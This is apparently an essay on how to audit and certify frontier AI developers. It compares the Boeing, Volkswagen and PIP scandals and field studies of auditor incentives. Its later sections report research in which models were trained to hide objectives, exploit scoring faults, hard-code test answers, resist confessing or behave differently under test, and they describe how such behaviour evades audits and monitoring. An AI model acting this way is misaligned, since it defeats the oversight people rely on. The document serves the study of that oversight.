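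The law also restricts delegation. According to a summary by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020), the FAA must approve each new company representative and can't delegate certification of a critical design feature until it has validated the assumptions about how people will behave. Nobody may forbid representatives to talk to FAA staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the law repealed 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to make full use of delegation.

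This duty to disclose is the best remedy for this case because it would have covered both the 2012 simulator result and the 2016 redesign. But the fine looks too small. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and Southwest had initially ordered 150. The fine for one violation would be no more than the discount on a single aircraft. The threat of a fraud prosecution is probably a better deterrent.

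The evidence that the reforms worked is mixed. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA certified the largest model, the 737 MAX 10, in October 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing (2026) says that the model has an enhanced system for measuring the wing's angle. Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. The aircraft is probably safer as a result, but long scrutiny doesn't prove that the applicant disclosed everything.

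Other evidence is less encouraging. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open in mid-2026. One concerns the rule for adding new technology to old designs, and the other concerns procedures at the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA office that agreed to take MCAS out of the manual.

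The 2020 law also did little about manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. An inspector general's audit found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). That authority covers individual aircraft, not design approval.

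For an AI developer, the equivalent of the 2012 simulator result would be an internal test in which a model did something dangerous. A duty to report such results seems sensible, but nobody can list the failure modes of a large language model the way Boeing's engineers could for MCAS, which was a distinct function with a known trigger. They could work out what would happen if the sensor failed. AI systems also change far more often than aircraft designs. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

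### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A legal duty to disclose did not stop Volkswagen from hiding how its diesel cars controlled emissions. US rules required carmakers to describe in their applications any device that altered how the emissions controls worked. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with undeclared software that detected laboratory tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

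The EPA was the certifier, and the laboratory results it saw were accurate. But the tests followed a published driving pattern on rollers, so the software could easily recognise them, and the results were nearly useless for predicting emissions on the road.

Outsiders found the gap between laboratory and road emissions almost by accident. In 2013 a West Virginia University team, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation on a budget of about $50,000, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

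The team published its results in May 2014, but they showed only that something was wrong. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception to regulators in September 2015, after they threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. Cheap outside testing exposed the gap, but regulators needed another 16 months and the power to refuse a certificate to get the explanation.

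About 482,000 of the cars were in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at 11 million. One study estimated that the excess pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. Another attributed about 1,200 early deaths in Europe to the affected cars sold in Germany. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three US criminal charges and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. This was in addition to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, which went largely to buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

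A test that Volkswagen's cars couldn't detect exposed the company's cheating. Access to the software might also have exposed it. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a potential cheating device in more than 400. But they knew what to look for, which a certifier reading the same code in 2009 would not have known.

Within days of making the case public, the EPA warned carmakers that it might test cars under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. The European Union required on-road tests with portable equipment for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests. Since September 2020, another EU law has let the European Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per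 car.

Of the three sets of reforms, on-road testing has the best evidence. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that modern diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road. Roadside sensors have since measured much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the on-road rules than from those approved shortly before. This evidence is convincing because outsiders measured the pollution directly, without relying on the carmakers. The scandal was not the only reason for the reform, since the EU had been preparing on-road tests before it broke. A European Parliament inquiry found that authorities had known of a gap between laboratory and road emissions since at least 2004 or 2005, so they had been slow to act on what they knew.

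AI models that behave differently under test pose a similar but harder problem. Nitrogen oxides have a legal limit and an instrument that measures them, but no comparable instrument exists for the safety of an AI system. Researchers could also hire a Volkswagen to test, whereas nobody outside a frontier developer can hire its internal models. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so somebody at the company could confess, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

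### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants in the south of France. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which first certified PIP's quality system in 1997. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with a gel it made from cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel specified in its approved design. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV Rheinland.

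Staff had plenty of opportunity to do so. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit in advance. In that period it saw a tidy factory and a file describing the approved gel, but it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

Surgeons in France noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medical products regulator visited the factory and found the unapproved gel, and the regulator stopped sales that month. The US Food and Drug Administration had already listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice at PIP's plant in 2000, in connection with a different, saline-filled implant, but PIP kept its European certificate for another decade.

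About 300,000 women, possibly more, had received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

Courts then had to decide what TÜV Rheinland should have done. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued it for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test products. They had to take all necessary steps only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply.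 That June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim. But in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud.

The European ruling may have been a fair reading of the law at the time, but the system under that law was weak. A certifier had to investigate further only if it had grounds for suspicion, and an applicant with advance notice could remove anything suspicious before the certifier arrived.

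Each of three fairly simple checks could have exposed PIP: a surprise visit, a laboratory test of implants taken from stock, or a comparison of how much approved gel it bought with how many implants it sold. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended all three, with unannounced audits at least once every three years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits mandatory, but only once every five years. Even that schedule would have meant at least one surprise visit during the roughly nine years PIP used unapproved gel.

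It's difficult to say whether the new audits work. Notified bodies generally don't publish their findings, so outsiders can't compare the results of announced and unannounced visits. There hasn't been another scandal on the scale of PIP, which is mildly encouraging, but PIP went undetected for most of a decade.

The obvious AI equivalent would be a developer that submits one model for certification and sells access to another. A surprise visit would be less useful here, because a developer can switch models in seconds, much faster than PIP could have hidden drums of silicone. An auditor would need a way to check which model was running. Records of computing use might provide some of the evidence that gel invoices could have provided about PIP, for example by revealing a large training run that the developer hadn't mentioned. But the same computers can serve many projects, so a mismatch in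 these records would be harder to interpret than a gap in gel purchases.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators study disasters, so their reports can show how a fact got past a certifier but not how often that happens. No official inquiry examines the many appliances that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, certified and that never caught fire. Those appliances may have avoided fires because the testing was good, the manufacturers were honest or everyone was lucky. Undetected frauds are also missing from the record.

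Hindsight also makes the remedies look easier than they were. An investigator who knows that MCAS brought down two aircraft can search Boeing's emails for it. In 2016 an FAA engineer with the same access would have had to find a few worrying messages among a huge number of routine ones, without knowing which system would fail.

Comparing whole industries doesn't solve the problem. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aviation auditing. That is formally true, but the FAA had delegated nearly 90 per cent of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. They also acknowledge that they did not directly measure the regimes' effectiveness. To find out whether a remedy prevents failures, researchers have to compare applicants that faced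 it with similar applicants that didn't, including all those that had no failures.

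## Field studies of who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 industrial plants and worked with the state's environmental regulator to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors there. The other plants stayed under the old rules.

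### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. The safeguards are strict on paper. Each audit team must have four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator must recertify the team every two years. A firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

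Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

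Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the untreated plants, where the auditors weren't expecting it. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of the plants as within the legal limit, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. According to the repeat measurements, 59 per cent were over the limit and only 19 per cent were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

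At the treated plants, auditors overstated it by only about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, with 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked for both treated and untreated plants at once, up from nine in the first year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treated plant than at an untreated one. This is probably the most useful finding for AI certification, because the same auditors reported more honestly when their terms changed. A licensing scheme that only tried to exclude dishonest firms would not have addressed this problem.

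Treated plants also polluted less than untreated ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic water pollution, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the increase of under 3 percentage points in the share of readings within the limit.

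The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, which fits how the regulator penalised plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected someone to act on them. The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain, because capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

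Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the package as a whole caused the change in reporting, but it can't separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat measurements an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings. A regulator that copied only the central pool should not expect the same results.

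The trial lasted two years, and the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Auditors also still arranged their visits in advance, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for that day. The reform made auditors more willing to report what they measured but gave them no new way to find out what a plant was hiding.

### Who pays for bond ratings

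The best evidence on large companies comes from credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

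In an earlier summary, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average increase in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, as one would expect if it was trying to please the customers who paid most or needed the most help.

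Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out changes that affected all bond ratings, but not other changes at S&P around 1974. The study also covers only one switch by one company. A larger problem is that Jiang and colleagues measured how high the ratings were, and higher ratings aren't necessarily worse.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and reaches a more favourable conclusion. After the switches, the agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those that charged investors. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. If so, a payment that makes a certifier less independent could also reduce the information asymmetry, because a developer might disclose more to an auditor it had hired than to one hired by somebody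 else.

Other studies complicate both accounts. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more incentive to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. Clients get to know the agency over a long relationship, even if the agency also learns about them.

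Charging investors doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want risky bonds with safe ratings, because the ratings let them avoid holding extra capital. Similarly, an AI certifier paid by customers might not be strict, because a business that wants to use a model and needs a certificate to satisfy its own regulator might also prefer an easy pass.

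### Competition among vehicle inspectors

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year. A test costs only $11 or $27, depending on the area, but a station that loses a loyal customer can also lose repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

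Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. Because only 7 per cent of cars fail, one more competitor means that about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Nobody assigned stations to neighbourhoods at random, so areas with many stations could differ from others in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets and had no customers to lose. Having more stations nearby did not raise these stations' pass rates. Bennett and colleagues also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's diagnostic memory, and the rules made this easier with cars from before the 2001 model year. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars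 and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The study did not measure the cars' actual emissions, but its results are hard to explain without cheating.

New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. This is a bad sign for AI, because many firms that would seek verifier licences are new and need customers.

In 2010 New York also carried out nearly 7,000 audits of stations, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The link between competition and leniency persisted despite this enforcement. Enforcement may have kept the effect small, but nobody knows how lenient the stations would have been without it.

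### A market with six applicants

The White House pledge to hire external auditors covers six companies, whereas the Gujarat trial had 473 plants and New York has millions of drivers. Having so few potential clients probably makes the conflict of interest worse, because each client is likely to be a larger share of an auditor's business. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so one plant was about 7 per cent of a full workload. If three verifiers shared six frontier developers equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half of its frontier business.

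Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who found that an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from an investor-paid agency's when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a review of lessons from financial markets for AI regulators, discusses the usual counterargument that an auditor won't risk its reputation with many clients to please one of them. Critics respond that fees from a single client can outweigh the value of that reputation, and that outsiders often can't tell when an auditor has failed, even afterwards.

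Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have better incentives when there are few of them, because each has more of a reputation to protect, but they add that American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. The New York results also suggest that auditors are less lenient when they have fewer competitors. A single verifier for all frontier developers couldn't lose them to a rival. But a monopoly has its own problems. In Lizzeri's model, a monopoly certifier profits by revealing very little.

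The Gujarat reform would also be harder to copy in AI certification. Auditors need time to learn how a frontier developer works, so a new assignment every year would waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues recommend longer assignments in such cases. Repeat measurements are also harder, because two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams that test the same model may get very different results if one writes better prompts. Repeats would work well for tests with a fixed procedure, but much less well for judgments such as whether a developer's safety plan is adequate.

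An equally convincing trial on frontier developers is unlikely because there are so few of them. With three companies in each group, one unusual company could decide the result. Evidence from other industries will have to suffice, at least on the question of who should choose and pay the auditor.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

*Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) summarises proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would certify AI developers under a government licence. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, opposes these proposals. In Weil's summary, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers would have to pay for oversight by private regulators that governments license and hold accountable. The policy writer Dean Ball calls his version "private governance"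 and compares it to bank supervision.

The most concrete version of Ball's ideas is *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, from Fathom, a non-profit that has turned them into model legislation. A government sets safety outcomes, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) then work out technical criteria and check the models of any company that volunteers. Companies that pass get a seal of approval, and a state could add some protection against lawsuits. A model loses its certification if it falls below the standard, and an IVO loses its licence if it is no longer independent of industry.

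The best argument for this is that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and rules written in advance can't keep up with the technology. Specialist verifiers could revise their tests as models change, and competition would give them a reason to develop better ones. A seal that customers valued would also let careful developers charge for safety. By July 2026, Connecticut had enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, and California's SB 813 had failed.

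The field evidence shows that private verification can work, which supports part of this case. Private firms carried out the audits in both halves of the Gujarat trial, and they were mostly truthful once someone other than the companies they audited chose, paid and checked them. But in the bills and laws that Weil discusses, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Fathom promises that the verifiers will be fully independent from industry but does not say who will pay them.

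Weil argues that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier, as issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Competition, which is supposed to improve verification, would then make it worse. Protection from lawsuits would also give developers less reason to reduce risk in ways that don't count towards the certificate.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. The Gujarat study does not test this fairly, because the regulator there could revoke an auditor's certification but barely looked at the audits. New York enforced its rules more actively, and the measured effect of competition there was small.

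Weil answers that a government able to police the verifiers' technical judgments would have little need for verifiers. This seems too strong. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings at treated plants, which takes far fewer people than auditing every plant. A government that can't staff all the audits might still be able to check a sample of them, but it would need some experts of its own, not just a licensing office that reads the verifiers' reports.

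### Insurers that pay for their mistakes

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance and make the insurer the verifier. The insurer has reason to assess a developer's risk accurately, because it must pay the claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client to a competitor if it overestimates it. Insurers could hire the same specialists as an IVO. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires judging which models are safe.

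This would help with hidden actions, because the insurer's money stays at risk after the first assessment, which gives the insurer a reason to keep watching the developer. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would also charge more when they couldn't tell how risky a developer was, so the developer would have a financial reason to be open with them.

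Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as proof that private certification works, but Weil thinks UL's history favours insurance. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned down. UL earned its authority while it answered to those insurers.

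Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today, which looks like the same conflict of interest Weil objects to. He explains that the arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want rigorous testing. An AI model could harm people who have never used it, for example by carrying out a cyberattack on another company, and its customers have less reason to care about that. Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay for those accidents too.

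The findings from Gujarat and New York fit this explanation, since pollution mostly harms bystanders and the auditors were lenient. Bond ratings fit it less well, because S&P's ratings rose when issuers started to pay, even though investors lose their own money when a bond defaults. Either the higher ratings were accurate, as the 2014 study suggests, or the risk of harm to customers does less to keep certifiers honest than Weil assumes.

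None of these field studies tested insurers as verifiers. The closest evidence is the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, where reporting seems to have improved once auditors' pay depended on being right. But those auditors could expect a repeat measurement within weeks. An insurer learns it was wrong when a claim arrives, which might be years later, or never if nobody traces the harm to the model. The developer would also choose its insurer, and an insurer desperate for business could charge too little and hope nothing went wrong before the policy ended. Weil acknowledges that bearing the risk isn't sufficient, because insurers also need enough capital and the developer has to keep a share of the losses.

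Weil's more important concession is that an extreme and very unlikely disaster would hardly affect the premium, because it will probably never happen and would cost far more than the insurer could pay if it did. For that kind of risk, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He mentions an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says no private pool of capital could cover a loss of that size.

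For these risks, he would require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for a model that breaks out of a test environment, since small breaches would produce claims before a large one did. It's less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first claim might come from the catastrophe itself. Catastrophic risk is a large part of the reason for certifying frontier models, so insurance alone isn't enough.

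### Assigned auditors, public assessors and overseers

Pooled fees and assigned auditors have the strongest evidence because the Gujarat trial tested them, together with repeat measurements. In a similar scheme for AI, a public body would collect fees from developers, set a price high enough to pay for serious testing, and assign each developer an auditor for several years. Gujarat's pool came from money raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would need a levy. It would also need a legal duty to cooperate, since a developer might be less open with an auditor it hadn't chosen. The 2014 bond-rating study suggests that this could happen.

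Governments could also audit AI models themselves. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests, those that concern critical risks or need access to a model's internals. Private firms could review company governance and run simpler black-box tests under public oversight. Having few frontier developers to examine makes the government's task easier, but Stein and colleagues still estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff.

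A public assessor doesn't depend on the developer for business, which removes the conflict of interest these studies examine. It can still fail for other reasons, and Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed not to be working. The case for public assessors is strongest where the risk is too large to insure and the information is too sensitive to give to a private firm, but none of these field studies compares public assessors with private ones.

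A milder option is to let developers choose and pay their auditors, but set up a body to supervise the auditors. The United States did this for financial audits in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for compulsory auditor rotation, which Congress did not adopt. Langenbucher proposes something similar for AI, with accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies, and a structure like an audit committee inside the client to deal with the auditor. But applicants under the AI Act choose their own notified body, so these rules would have to counter the same incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

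An overseer would also have to watch what the audits cover, because independent auditors can't do much if the scope is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

The unannounced repeat measurement is the most useful part of the Gujarat trial for an overseer to copy. Late in the trial, audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at untreated plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that rechecks were possible there as well. They call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that rerunning some of an auditor's tests could make the auditor more honest even if the developer still hires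 it.

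## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Even the reformed audits in Gujarat couldn't find what a plant was hiding. AI researchers can study that problem directly by putting a known flaw in a model, giving auditors different kinds of access and seeing who finds it. Deeper access often helps in these experiments, but how much it helps depends on the question, and auditors who have it can still miss the flaw.

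### The ladder of access

In the earlier example, a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen. An auditor who sees only outputs can rephrase the question many times, but another refusal won't show whether the model is able to answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results depend on the auditor's prompting techniques, because nobody can try every possible input.

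Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who can read this reasoning might find the facts in it, along with a decision to withhold them. But this evidence is becoming less reliable. According to the British government's AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

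The next step is to let the auditor train the model further. If a little training on unrelated requests stops the refusals and the model then answers correctly, the knowledge was already in the model.

An auditor who has the model's internal parameters can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and look for patterns that accompany lying or hidden knowledge. Searching the training data for texts about the pathogen may settle the question more directly.

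Internal documents and staff are the auditor's best way to learn about a company's discarded tests, which leave no trace in a model's parameters. The auditor can also learn from documents what the company's policy was and ask staff whether anyone followed it.

Papers define the usual levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access* classes the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words as grey-box access, a middle category between black-box and white-box. Brundage and colleagues include them at the lowest level of their scheme, alongside black-box access. A contract for "black-box access" should therefore list what the auditor will get.

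### Four levels of assurance

That scheme consists of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, its reasoning traces and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
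| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, incident records and interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models, the training data and the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
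| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with short-notice inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. An AAL-2 auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers use, and reruns a sample of the company's own tests, which can catch a developer that submitted only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But an auditor at either level is unlikely to detect fraud, and PIP's factory, which kept tidy files and hid its silicone, might well have passed the equivalent of either audit.

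Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An AAL-3 auditor has to know about every major training run, which requires an account of the company's computer use complete enough to expose a secret run. They describe this as technically challenging. AAL-3 also requires automated monitoring that detects drift in a model's behaviour, and someone other than the company has to pay. AAL-4 adds hardware that can prove what it ran, and requires destroying sample chips to check for tampering. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

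The levels are a proposal based on practice in other industries. Nobody has measured what share of problems an auditor would find at each level.

### Finding a hidden objective

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. According to *Expanding External Access*, one reason they gave was that black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

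The following year, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors in an "auditing game". They trained a language model to exploit faults in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model inputs and receive its outputs through an API.

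The game doesn't show that auditors need a model's parameters. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a successful team as having both the parameters and the training data, so either may have made the difference. Also, only one team had restricted access, and that team may simply have been weaker.

Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it in *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn activations into something a person can read. In one run, an agent used such a tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

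Even with all that access, a single agent uncovered the objective only 13 per cent of the time. It often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar model.

### When looking inside helps

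AuditBench repeats this kind of test on 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as praising everything that Anthropic researchers do or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, only one of which had to be right.

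With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised that to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the target model continued outside its usual role as an assistant. White-box tools, which look inside the model, helped less. They raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 or 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

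The white-box tools often produced real evidence that the agent couldn't use. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A tool picked up internal activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, led them to falsely confess to misbehaviour. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22 per cent.

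These results don't justify limiting auditors to the access the public has. Sheshadri and colleagues classify the best-performing tool as black-box, but an ordinary chat window doesn't let users make a model continue raw text. The agent was also much weaker than today's best models, and a stronger agent might benefit more from the same white-box tools.

Goyal and colleagues make the most systematic comparison. For each of three tasks, they vary how far into a model the auditor can see, how many queries it can make and how large a detector it can train.

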